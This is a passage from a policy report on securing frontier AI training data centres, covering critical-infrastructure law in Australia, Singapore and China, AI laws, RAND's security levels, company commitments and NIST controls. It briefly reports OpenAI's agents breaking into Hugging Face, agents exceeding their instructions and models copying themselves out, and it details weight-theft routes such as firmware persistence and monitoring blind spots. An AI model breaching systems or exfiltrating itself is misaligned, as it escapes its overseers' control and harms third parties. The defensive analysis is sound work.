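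In these examples, companies and police didn't need a new sector to watch protesters, and a memorandum would not give them any new legal power to do so. It could still make the practice more common by giving companies a regular channel to federal agencies and a stronger claim on their attention. The violence of 2026 makes some monitoring reasonable, since an operator has to know if someone is planning to burn down its substation. But the same analysts may also be following people who only want to speak at a planning meeting.

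ARI's paper covers the subject only briefly, proposing that the intelligence agencies assess risks to AI and share their findings with companies "as permitted by law and regulation". That condition limits what the government may share with companies, but not what companies report about their critics. Neither ARI nor the American Security Project proposes restricting such reports to suspected crimes and credible threats of violence, which would address much of the objection without weakening a site's defences.

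## Australia, Singapore and China: designation by customer, by service and by state decision

Australia, Singapore and China, unlike the United States, have each passed laws that can impose security duties on private data centres as such. Australia selects sites by whose data they hold, and Singapore by the service they provide and how much electricity they can supply. In China, officials decide which systems are critical and tell the operators.

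### Australia: whose data the site holds

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 originally regulated electricity, gas, water and ports. The *Security Legislation Amendment (Critical Infrastructure) Act 2021* extended it to several more sectors, including data storage and processing.

Under section 12F, a data centre is critical if its operator uses it wholly or primarily to sell data storage or processing to certain customers, including federal, state and territory governments. Companies responsible for other critical assets, such as a bank or a gas pipeline, also count as such customers if the service involves "business critical data". That term covers personal information about at least 20,000 people, as well as information needed to run or protect the critical asset. There is no minimum size, but the operator must know it is serving such a customer.

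A data centre often can't tell what its customers store, so the customer has to tell it. According to *SOCI Act 2018 for data storage and processing*, from the regulator CISC, a company responsible for a critical asset must notify any outside provider that holds its business critical data. A company that fails to do so risks a civil penalty.

A 2 MW hall storing tax records could therefore be critical infrastructure when a gigawatt training campus is not. Neither of the 200 MW campuses from the British example would normally qualify if it were in New South Wales. The property company's customer, the developer that rents its halls, is neither a government body nor responsible for a critical asset. The developer that owns its campus has no customer there. Selling access to a finished model might not change the result, because the operator would have to use the site primarily for such services,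 and a training site is used mainly for training.

The Act does cover some smaller AI projects. The Australian Government's *Security of Critical Infrastructure and Other Legislation Amendment (Enhanced Response and Prevention)* (2024) expanded the definition of a critical asset to include the company's own storage systems for business critical data, if a problem there could affect the asset. The change followed the theft of millions of customer records from the telecoms company Optus and the health insurer Medibank in 2022. If an electricity company trained a modest model on data about its grid, the law could cover the system storing that data, but it would not cover a frontier developer's checkpoints.

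The minister can fill this gap by privately declaring a site critical. The site must relate to one of the Act's sectors and be critical to the country's stability, defence or national security, and publicising its status must pose a risk. A frontier training site could meet the national security test without serving any customers. Whether it relates to a listed sector is less certain, because the Australian Government defined the data sector in 2021 as companies that provide storage or processing services. A developer working only for itself may not provide such services, though its research might bring it into the higher education and research sector.

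Operators of critical data centres generally have to keep a written risk management programme and send the government an annual report on it, approved by their board. The programme covers four kinds of hazard:

- **Cyber.** The operator follows a recognised security standard.
- **Personnel.** It identifies the workers who could do serious damage and checks that they are suitable.
- **Supply chain.** It prepares for interrupted deliveries and for suppliers who misuse their access.
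- **Physical and natural.** It controls entry to the most important parts of the site and plans for events such as fires and floods.

The Act covers harm to the confidentiality of stored information as well as to the site's availability, so a designated training site would have to plan for the theft of a checkpoint. However, the 2023 rules accept even the lowest level of the Essential Eight, a set of defences published by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber intelligence agency. ASD designed that level to stop attackers who rely on widely available tools, so a site that did no more would be poorly protected against a foreign intelligence service. Since 2024 the regulator has been able to order an operator to correct a seriously deficient programme.

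The government can also intervene in a serious incident that affects a critical asset, if no other law offers a practical response. The home affairs minister can authorise orders to the companies involved. As a last resort in a cyberattack, ASD can enter a company's systems if the prime minister and the defence minister agree. When Parliament was considering this power, technology companies objected that outsiders who did not know a network could make an incident worse. Using the power at a training site would also give ASD access to systems that hold the model weights.

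Parliament has since widened the power to give orders. The Act's contents list in 2022 mentioned only responses to cyber incidents, while the version published by the Australian Government (2026) covers incidents of any kind. The minister could therefore authorise orders after a drone strike on a critical data centre, but ASD's power to intervene still applies only to cyberattacks.

### Singapore: what the site provides

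In May 2024, Singapore's Parliament passed amendments extending the Cybersecurity Act to "foundational digital infrastructure", the services on which many other digital services depend. Under a new Part 3D, the Commissioner of Cybersecurity can designate major providers of cloud and data centre services. According to WongPartnership's *2024 Amendments to the Cybersecurity Act 2018 of Singapore* (2024), designated providers must report incidents, cooperate with the Commissioner and follow codes of practice.

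Part 3D, which contains these duties, did not take effect with other parts of the amendments on 31 October 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *Provisions in Singapore's Cybersecurity (Amendment) Act came into force*. By early December 2026, there was still no announcement that it had taken effect.

Singapore's Digital Infrastructure Bill, which Parliament passed in October 2026, adds protection against fires, power failures and other physical risks. In *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026), the digital ministry (MDDI) justifies the bill by citing past outages. In October 2023 a cooling failure at one data centre disrupted major banks for more than 12 hours, and 2.5 million payment and cash machine transactions failed. The ministry also cites a power surge and a fire.

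The Parliament of Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026), as introduced in September, sets two conditions for a security licence. The site must be designed to supply at least 10 MW to its computing equipment, and losing or impairing the service must be likely to disrupt a large number of businesses or organisations that rely on it. The bill adapts its definition of a data centre service from the EU's NIS2 directive and its measure of power from West Virginia law.

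If the two 200 MW campuses were in Singapore, the property company would easily meet the first condition but could dispute the second, because it has one tenant and no outside business yet relies on a model still in training. The regulator, IMDA, could reply that the government set the 10 MW threshold to identify the sites whose disruption matters most, so any site above it should count. The wording favours the property company, because it makes likely disruption a separate condition and does not treat size as proof of it.

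The Bill excludes a data centre that only its operator uses, unless the operator uses it to provide cloud services to unrelated customers. A developer that owned its campus, trained models in half of the halls and sold computing time from the rest would fall partly under the exclusion and partly under the exception. If it moved the campus into a subsidiary, the subsidiary would probably lose the exclusion, because the Bill counts hosting another party's computers as a service and does not require the other party to be unrelated.

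A licensed operator will have to protect the physical and cyber security of its service, reduce the risk of interruptions, plan for recovery and report incidents. The Bill treats a loss of confidentiality or integrity in customers' data as an impairment of the service, so theft and tampering count as well as outages. But MDDI's *Public Consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) says that the duties will not cover customers' own equipment beyond what the operator controls. An operator that leases space to an AI developer would therefore have to secure the halls but not the developer's servers.

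The Bill's emergency power also applies only when the emergency arises from "a threat to the continuous provision" of a major service. A minister can then order almost anyone to take protective measures, and a person who refuses without a reasonable excuse can go to prison for up to ten years. To stop a planned theft of model weights, the minister would have to use a broader power in the Cybersecurity Act that covers serious and imminent threats to national security.

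Two other parts of the Cybersecurity Act suit a training site better. The first, in force since October 2025, lets the Commissioner designate a system for a limited period when the risk of attack is high and an attack could harm the national interest. CSA's *Provisions in the Cybersecurity (Amendment) Act to Come Into Force* (2025) gives elections and vaccine distribution as examples. A training run is also temporary, so the Commissioner could in principle designate a cluster for the months it spends training an important model.

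The second covers "entities of special cybersecurity interest" and had not taken effect when Hogan Lovells described the changes. These entities include organisations holding sensitive data that could seriously harm the country if it leaked, a description that fits a frontier developer well. The list of entities will be secret to avoid drawing attackers' attention to them, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Amendments to Cybersecurity Act 2018*.

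The Digital Infrastructure Bill also requires a separate licence, mainly about energy efficiency, for most data centres of 3 MW or more, even those that serve only their owner. Through this licence, IMDA will learn about significant changes in ownership. The government can also enforce promises that operators made to win new capacity, including "strategic" ones. Singapore has only about 1,600 MW of data centre capacity, little more than Colossus 2, so companies compete for permission to build. Officials could therefore ask a developer to protect its model weights in return for capacity. However, Lee reports that some members of parliament already worry that the new rules will send investment to neighbouring countries.

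Singapore's government has not yet written the detailed security rules or announced when the licences will become compulsory. Once they do, existing operators will have six months to apply and can continue operating until IMDA decides on their applications.

### China: what officials decide is critical

China's Cybersecurity Law has imposed extra duties on operators of "critical information infrastructure" since 2017. DigiChina's *After 5 Years, China’s Cybersecurity Rules for Critical Infrastructure Come Into Focus* (2021) recounts that for years companies could not tell who would be in that category. The State Council, China's cabinet, set out a procedure for identifying these operators in regulations that took effect in September 2021.

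China's definition of critical information infrastructure covers important systems in sectors such as energy, finance, public communications and defence technology. CMS Law-Now's *China publishes protection measures for critical information infrastructure* (2021) explains that the definition also covers other systems whose damage, impairment or breach could seriously harm national security, the economy or the public interest. The Chinese text specifically mentions data leaks.

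In China, each sector's regulator writes its own rules for identifying critical systems. It has to consider how important a system is to the sector's core work, how much harm would result if the system were destroyed, failed or leaked data, and how far the effects would spread to other sectors. The regulator then notifies the operators it has chosen and informs the Ministry of Public Security. If a major change to a system could affect its status, the operator must report the change, and the regulator has three months to decide again.

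This test fits model theft better than the main Australian and Singaporean tests because a site can qualify without customers. A regulator could reasonably conclude that a leak of a frontier model's weights would harm national security. It could also decide not to designate the site, and outsiders would not know because China publishes no list of designated operators.

Neither the 2021 regulations nor the amended Cybersecurity Law names AI computing centres as critical information infrastructure. State telecoms companies own many of these centres, and public communications is a listed sector, so regulators may well have designated some. It is harder to predict whether they would designate a private developer. China Briefing's *Critical Information Infrastructure in China* found in 2021 that the regulations left many companies unsure whether they were covered. Companies that are not designated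 still have the Cybersecurity Law's general duties for all network operators.

Designated operators must "safeguard the integrity, confidentiality, and usability of data", according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2021). The *Regulations on the Security Protection of Critical Information Infrastructure* (2021), issued by China's State Council, require them to plan and build security measures together with the infrastructure, so the operator of a new training campus must design its protection before construction starts. Operators must also set up a dedicated security team, check the backgrounds of its head and of staff in key posts, and test their defences at least once a year.

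In China, purchases that might affect national security must pass a government review. In May 2023, after such a review, the Cyberspace Administration of China told operators of critical information infrastructure to stop buying products from Micron, an American maker of memory chips. A review can keep compromised equipment out of a training site, but it can also suddenly cut the site off from an important supplier.

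Operators must store personal information and "important data" from their Chinese operations inside the country, and need a security assessment before sending either abroad. If a regulator classed checkpoints as important data, a developer would need that assessment before keeping a backup overseas, though China is large enough to keep backups far from the training site within the country. The rule restricts developers but does little to prevent theft, because a thief would ignore it.

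Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. They added an article on AI that promises state support for research, training data and computing power, along with stronger risk monitoring and safety oversight. The article does not set security requirements for computing centres.

The amendments also raised fines, and the new scale still emphasises continuity of service. A company can be fined 500,000 to 2 million yuan if its security failures lead to a large data leak or a partial failure of critical infrastructure, and 2 million to 10 million yuan if the infrastructure loses its main functions. The law gives these outcomes as examples, so regulators might put the theft of a frontier model in the higher band. Even 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, is a tiny fraction of such a model's value.

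### The three tests compared

The table applies each country's main test to the two 200 MW campuses.

| | Australia | Singapore | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Sells storage or processing to governments or critical companies | Provides a service from a site of at least 10 MW, and many organisations rely on it | Damage, failure or a data leak could seriously harm the country |
| Who applies it | The operator, using information from customers; the minister can also declare a site critical | The operator applies to IMDA for a licence | The sector's regulator |
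| Campus rented to a developer | Normally outside | Above the size threshold, but open to dispute | Possible |
| Campus that a developer owns and uses only for training | Outside, unless the minister declares it critical | Outside the security licence | Possible |
| Main duties | Risk management programme covering cyber, personnel, supply chain and physical hazards | Physical and cyber security, recovery plans, incident reports | Staff checks, annual tests, procurement review, data storage in China |
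| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Bill passed; detailed rules and start date to come | In force |

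## Duties that attach to the model: AI laws, security levels and company commitments

The infrastructure law described so far often depends on serving outside customers, so a developer that trains its own models on its own campus can escape much of it. AI laws instead impose duties on whoever develops a sufficiently powerful model, wherever training takes place and whoever owns the building. The developer would therefore be responsible at both of the 200 MW campuses in the British example. At the rented campus, it would need lease terms that bind the landlord, because the landlord has no duties under these laws.

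### The EU AI Act

The most direct rule is *Article 55* of the EU's AI Act, which requires the provider of a general-purpose model "with systemic risk" to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The provider is the company that puts the model on the EU market, normally the developer.

The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A 200 MW campus with 140,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, would pass that threshold in about two days if each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second. The Commission can also apply the rule to a sufficiently capable model below the threshold.

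Foreign developers that sell in the EU have the same duty, so it can apply to a data centre in Texas. A developer might keep its best model for its own research and never release it. It is less clear whether the duty covers such a model, because the Act mostly concerns models that a company puts on the market or uses to provide a service.

For models that come under the Act, the European Commission's *Recital 115* says protection should cover, where appropriate, "the entire model lifecycle", which the Commission's guidelines count from the start of the main training run. The recital mentions theft, accidental leaks and unauthorised access, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets, along with physical access to them.

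The Act doesn't define "adequate". The fullest guidance is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that follows it can use it to show that it complies with Article 55. Under the Code's security commitment, a developer first sets a "Security Goal" naming the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and outsiders without state backing, plus any others it expects. It then has to:

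- keep a register of every copy of the weights, and encrypt them in storage and in transit
- guard and search the rooms that hold them
- restrict which people and programs can reach them
- check the backgrounds of staff with access, and guard against a model copying itself out
- have outside experts test the defences

A developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and can phase measures in as a model becomes more capable. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) points out that the appropriate measures depend on the Security Goal. Two developers could therefore both comply while preparing for very different attackers. A developer has to plan for foreign intelligence services if it expects them to target its weights, but the Code largely leaves the developer to judge whether they will.

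OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI, now SpaceXAI, signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these measures. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to obey Article 55 and must show compliance in some other way.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can demand information, get access to models and order recalls. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 must comply by August 2027. The Commission's powers rely heavily on documents and access to the model, which do not show how physical security works in practice, such as whether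 guards at a Texas campus check passes at night.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold the same 200 MW campus would reach in about three weeks. The main duties fall on developers whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A new company with no product to sell yet could therefore spend billions of dollars from investors on a training run and be exempt from most of the law.

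A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it at least once a year. Mayer Brown (2025) lists what the framework must cover, including how the developer secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This wording suits a training site better than most infrastructure law because it covers both theft and tampering, and applies before the model has any users.

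However, SB 53 sets no minimum level of protection. A developer that honestly described weak security and kept to that description would comply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that developers may also redact details to protect their security or trade secrets, so outsiders may struggle to judge how secure a developer is. The law is more useful as a way to enforce a company's published promises. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, though that is a small sum compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

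A company can still change those promises if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants AI to become a critical infrastructure sector, preferred New York's RAISE Act in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The version New York's legislature first passed required developers to have reasonable cybersecurity protections, so a court could have found a developer's security too weak even if the developer had described it accurately.

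New York's final RAISE Act is closer to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the amendments replaced much of the text with California's. They also adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

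New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and could still become stricter than California's. The state's Department of Financial Services can write and enforce rules under the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department has regulated the cyber security of financial companies for almost a decade, so it has more relevant experience than most AI regulators.

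### RAND's five security levels

None of these laws specifies how strong an attacker a developer should prepare for. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) addresses that question, based on interviews with 32 experts. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights, estimates which kinds of attacker could use each one, and groups the defences into five levels. The figures below come from the definitions of the attackers, as repeated in a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

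| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One amateur with several days and $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | One capable hacker with several weeks and $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Few people with access to weights, approval by more than one person, searches for hidden devices, two independent layers of defence |
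| SL4 | 100 specialists with state support, a year and $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four layers |
| SL5 | 1,000 specialists with state support, several years and $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top secret material, eight layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The attackers in the last two rows differ mainly in how much a state is willing to spend on one target. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, but that even they reserve SL5-type operations for a handful of top priorities. A frontier model could well be one of those priorities.

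RAND is also less confident about the top level. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. RAND judged in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible". Developers would need equipment that didn't yet exist, such as sealed hardware that lets people use a model without being able to copy it, and would probably need help from national security agencies.

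The levels reverse the priorities of infrastructure law, which mainly aims to keep services running. RAND considered only the theft of weights, not tampering or outages, so a site at SL4 might still be vulnerable to a drone or a poisoned data set. At SL5, security comes well ahead of availability. For example, staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault, so repairs might take longer than a regulator concerned mainly with continuity would accept.

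RAND also concludes that the requirements and resources in US critical infrastructure sectors are not enough to keep states out reliably. It cites a US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies can break into this infrastructure. If that is right, bringing a training site under infrastructure law would probably not raise it to SL4.

### Later work on methods and on level 5

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the levels to algorithmic insights, the methods that make models better or cheaper to train. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months because methods improved. A thief who learns a developer's latest methods can therefore train a similar model at much lower cost, without stealing the weights.

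Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts, who were most worried about human sources, including employees who say too much at a conference. The main defence is to divide the work so that few people know all of it. A developer can aim for different security levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that began in March 2025, is trying to turn RAND's top security level, SL5, into a standard that companies can build to. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on measures that take years to arrange, such as those involving buildings and chips. The project aims to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and put it into operation within six months of deciding to. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, but their companies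 do not necessarily endorse the draft.

The draft would cut the whole research network off from the outside world. The most sensitive models would sit in "weight enclaves" inside the network, each in a single building, where only approved code can run. Each building would follow parts of the US rules for rooms that hold top-level intelligence. Unlike RAND's 2024 levels, the draft is also meant to protect integrity and availability.

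Thiergart and colleagues expect SL5 to matter most when a developer is close to automating AI research. At that point, the developer may gain more from using a model internally than from selling it. Such a model is also the most likely to fall outside the EU AI Act, because the developer may have no reason to put it on the market.

Work is also under way on a standard for SL3, a lower target. The agenda that NIST (2026) published for a July workshop on AI data centres lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on the SL5 draft. Regulators and customers could check compliance with an SL3 standard much sooner than with an SL5 standard.

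### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. The company activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard in May 2025 with the model Claude Opus 4. The standard is meant to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not states that specifically target the company. At first, the only insiders it excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Eight days before activating the standard, Anthropic extended that exclusion to all "sophisticated insiders", according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

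The change puts ASL-3 below RAND's SL3 in one respect, despite the similar name. RAND's example of an SL3 insider is a senior member of the research team, who might well count as sophisticated. The controls Anthropic planned in 2024 are still substantial. They include temporary access to weights, which a colleague must approve, fake weights as bait for intruders, and sweeps for listening devices.

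In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safety and security measures. Version 3.0 (February 2026) separated what the company would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* contrasts this with the earlier promise to pause if safeguards were not ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company had expected some later safeguards to be difficult or impossible to achieve without governments.

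This weakened the most important promise in the policy, though Anthropic added others. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, along with reports on the risks of its models. Outside reviewers examine some of these reports. By April 2026 it had started the "moonshot" research projects in its roadmap, which include work on defending against the best-resourced attackers. Version 3.3 of the policy has applied since May.

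The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties security to what a model can do. A model with "High" capability needs stronger security controls, and one with "Critical" capability needs safeguards even during development. The framework does not promise a particular RAND level. A critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that the framework does not specify the response to Critical capability.

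That gap became urgent in August 2026, when Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds and that the company was rewriting the framework. The month before, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU Code.

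The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends RAND's SL2 for several dangerous capabilities, SL3 for a model that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate that research. SL4 would mean protection against most state operations. But Google DeepMind describes these measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and says its own adoption may depend on what other developers do.

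The other two companies promised less in their 2025 frameworks. xAI aimed to prevent theft by a "motivated non-state actor", which leaves out states. Meta named no attacker. If a model reached Meta's critical threshold, the company would limit access to a few experts and prevent theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Under that wording, Meta could justify leaving out almost any expensive measure because of its cost.

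Outsiders have little evidence of whether companies keep these promises. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a draft of the Code with developers' existing commitments and practices, but it relied on public documents, which show what a company has promised rather than how well its defences work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a policy paper, stated that no company met SL3 but gave no test results. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, a leader of the SL5 Task Force said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops. That would fail even SL2, which allows weights only on servers.

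### The dispute over the cost of level 5

The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and disagreed most about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

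Most researchers need to run experiments on a model but don't need to copy its weights. RAND argues that well-designed tools can allow the experiments while preventing copying, which removes much of the conflict between security and productivity. The draft SL5 standard similarly keeps most research outside the weight enclaves.

A training site is also easier to isolate from the internet than a site that answers users' requests, because disconnecting it doesn't interrupt a service to customers. A developer could therefore isolate its training campus first and accept a lower level of protection for the models it has already released.

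Supporters of SL5 add that waiting would cost more. Shielding is much easier to put into a new building than a finished one, and chip makers take years to add security features. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national programme to reach the top level. Nevo argues that AI systems are becoming part of the American economy and defence, which would give taxpayers a reason to share the cost.

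Sceptics reply that isolation conflicts with how developers now train models. When two campuses train one model together, they regularly exchange updates containing one number per parameter, so an update can be as large as the weights. If an enclave had an egress limit (a cap on how fast data can leave) of half a megabit per second, a thief would need about a year to send out the 2 terabytes of a trillion-parameter model, and the developer would need just as long to send one update of the same size. Compression would shorten both transfers.

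Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that staff might carry updates between sites on encrypted drives once a day, but they call this speculative and accept that training across several sites may be infeasible. Microsoft, which links campuses by fibre to train one model, would have to redesign its system or do the whole training run at one site. The draft also does not settle whether private companies can vet staff well enough, or whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned training data.

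Protecting methods could slow research even more than protecting weights. For the higher security levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list isolated workplaces and limits on travel and communication. A company can secure its weights while its researchers talk freely about everything else, but it can't protect their ideas without restricting those conversations. Some of the best researchers might leave for a competitor that lets them publish.

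Anthropic's argument for version 3.0 is also mainly about competitors. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer slows down to build better defences and the others don't, less responsible companies will take the lead. OpenAI's pause in August shows that a developer will sometimes accept a delay for safeguards. It is weaker evidence about the cost of SL5, because OpenAI was mainly concerned with containing its own models rather than keeping out foreign spies.

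Isolating weights at a single training site is easier to justify than applying SL5 to a whole company, because it affects fewer people and most of the cost is in construction and equipment. But nobody has shown that a frontier developer can work at SL5, so both sides are estimating its effect on research. A legal minimum for all developers would answer part of Anthropic's objection, because competitors under the same law would bear the same costs. It would not bind developers in other countries, whose governments may be the ones trying to steal the weights.

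## Securing the computers, networks and model files

Laws that require "appropriate" or "adequate" security do not specify what that means for a cluster of 100,000 chips. NIST has started to define it for the computers themselves in a draft, Special Publication (SP) 800-239, which it published on 27 July 2026 and opened for comment until 25 September. NIST's *News & Updates* page listed no revised or final version by 2 December.

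The draft is voluntary for private companies, but the law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), expects that it may be written into federal contracts, as NIST's general catalogue of security controls already has been. Wiley Rein also notes that the draft describes security as a responsibility shared by operators, tenants and model owners, but puts more emphasis on operators. At a rented campus, a contract with the same emphasis could make the landlord responsible for securing computers it doesn't control.

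The draft leaves the building, its control systems, suppliers and staff to a separate effort. These topics were on the agenda of NIST's July workshop, *Securing AI Data Center*, but NIST's list of publications includes no guidance from the separate effort so far.

### The four zones

Guo and Tomlinson's draft divides the data centre into four zones, using the scheme from SP 800-223 (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), which covers scientific supercomputers.

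To start a training job, a researcher logs in through the access zone, which connects the site to the outside world. Scheduling software in the management zone assigns the job to servers in the computing zone. Those servers read training data from the storage zone and write checkpoints back to it. Administrators configure all the machines from the management zone.

Guo and Tomlinson list most threats for the data centre as a whole, but the table places the main ones where an attacker would be most likely to use them.

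| Zone | What crosses its boundary | Main threats |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Logins, code and data coming in; results and models going out | Stolen accounts; floods of requests; repeated queries that let a rival imitate a model |
| Management | Administrators' commands, firmware updates, logs | Flaws in management controllers; hidden changes to firmware; insiders |
| Computing | Jobs from the scheduler; training data; checkpoints | Malicious software packages; programs that escape their isolated environment; data left in a chip's memory |
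| Storage | Data and outside models coming in; checkpoints in both directions | Theft of weights; poisoned data; altered checkpoints |

Some of these attacks don't require breaking in. In December 2022 attackers added a malicious package called torchtriton to the software that PyTorch, a popular tool for training models, relied on. A site that installed it would have let the attackers' code in past its own login checks. Guo and Tomlinson also cite research in which attackers badly reduced a model's accuracy by causing errors in a GPU's memory. That attack and the theft of data left behind in a chip are more dangerous where several customers share hardware than where one developer has the whole cluster.

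Much of the draft's advice on the access zone concerns models that already answer requests. A training site may not need a public gateway, but it does need data transfer nodes, the servers that move large files in and out. Guo and Tomlinson note that high-security sites can limit the speed of traffic in both directions.

### Why ordinary controls fit poorly

The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used security standards with the needs of a single-owner site that trains frontier models. The standards included NIST's catalogue and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The foundation found that the standards work well in the settings they were written for but were not designed for training clusters.

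Most of a training cluster's traffic stays inside the site, so a firewall at the edge does not inspect it. If 100,000 chips each have a connection of 400 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), the network can carry up to 40 million Gbit/s, far more than any firewall inside the site could inspect. The chips also use remote direct memory access, which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving its operating system. Security software running on that operating system may therefore not detect these transfers.

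*High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) suggests inspecting a copy of large data flows in and out of a supercomputer, so that the original traffic isn't delayed. This can reveal a theft, but perhaps only after the data has left.

Management controllers are a similar blind spot because antivirus software on the main operating system can't check them. The Foundation adds that developers have little bargaining power over firmware because so few companies make the hardware.

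Checkpoints are a problem partly because existing standards don't classify them as critical data. Guo and colleagues observe in a 2025 draft that a supercomputer's intermediate results often have "little innate value". That is true of many physics simulations, where scientists mainly want the final answer, but the intermediate results from late in a training run are checkpoints that contain a nearly finished model.

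Responding to an attack is also unusually expensive. Suppose a campus has 140,000 chips and an hour of computing on each is worth $2. Stopping the run for a day to investigate would cost about $6.7 million. If investigators found that an intruder had been inside for three weeks and could have altered the model, returning to a checkpoint from before the intrusion would discard about $140 million of computing. These costs give engineers a strong incentive to treat a suspicious login as harmless.

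The Foundation therefore recommends writing plans in advance for stolen weights, poisoned checkpoints and manipulated training data. A plan can specify who may stop the training run and on what evidence. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, covers the related problem of AI agents that exceed their instructions. It advises checking containment before letting the agents resume.

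### Isolating the management network

The Foundation would treat the management network as "Tier 0", the security industry's term for systems that control all the others. Researchers' accounts should have no route to it. In Guo and colleagues' draft, administrators enter only by an approved path that ordinary users don't share, such as a single hardened gateway. Ordinary users' software stays out of the management and storage zones.

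This arrangement prevents a thief from using a researcher's stolen password to reach the controllers, but a thief who takes over an administrator's session can still reach them. Each controller also sits on the same motherboard as the server it manages, so someone who takes full control of a server may be able to move to its controller, and from there to other controllers on the management network. A careful operator would therefore let each controller communicate only with the gateway.

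Maintenance can also weaken the management network's isolation. If a hardware supplier has a remote connection for diagnosing faults, that connection is another way into the network, and the operator needs to close it when nobody is using it.

### Checking firmware with a hardware root of trust

An attacker who changes a server's firmware can keep control of the server even after the operator wipes the disk and reinstalls the operating system. A hardware root of trust, a component whose basic functions nobody can alter after manufacture, makes such changes easier to catch. It checks the digital signature on the first piece of firmware when the server starts. If the signature is valid, that piece runs and checks the next one, and so on up to the operating system. The component can also record a fingerprint of each piece, so that other computers can refuse to send work or encryption keys to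 a server with unexpected firmware.

A signature proves who issued the firmware, not that it is safe. A server will accept a flawed version that the manufacturer signed, including an old one with a well-known flaw, unless the operator has blocked it. The check takes place at start-up, so a server in the middle of a training run may go weeks without one. Network cards, storage controllers and accelerators also have their own firmware, and an attacker can hide in any component that the checks leave out.

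### Confidential computing

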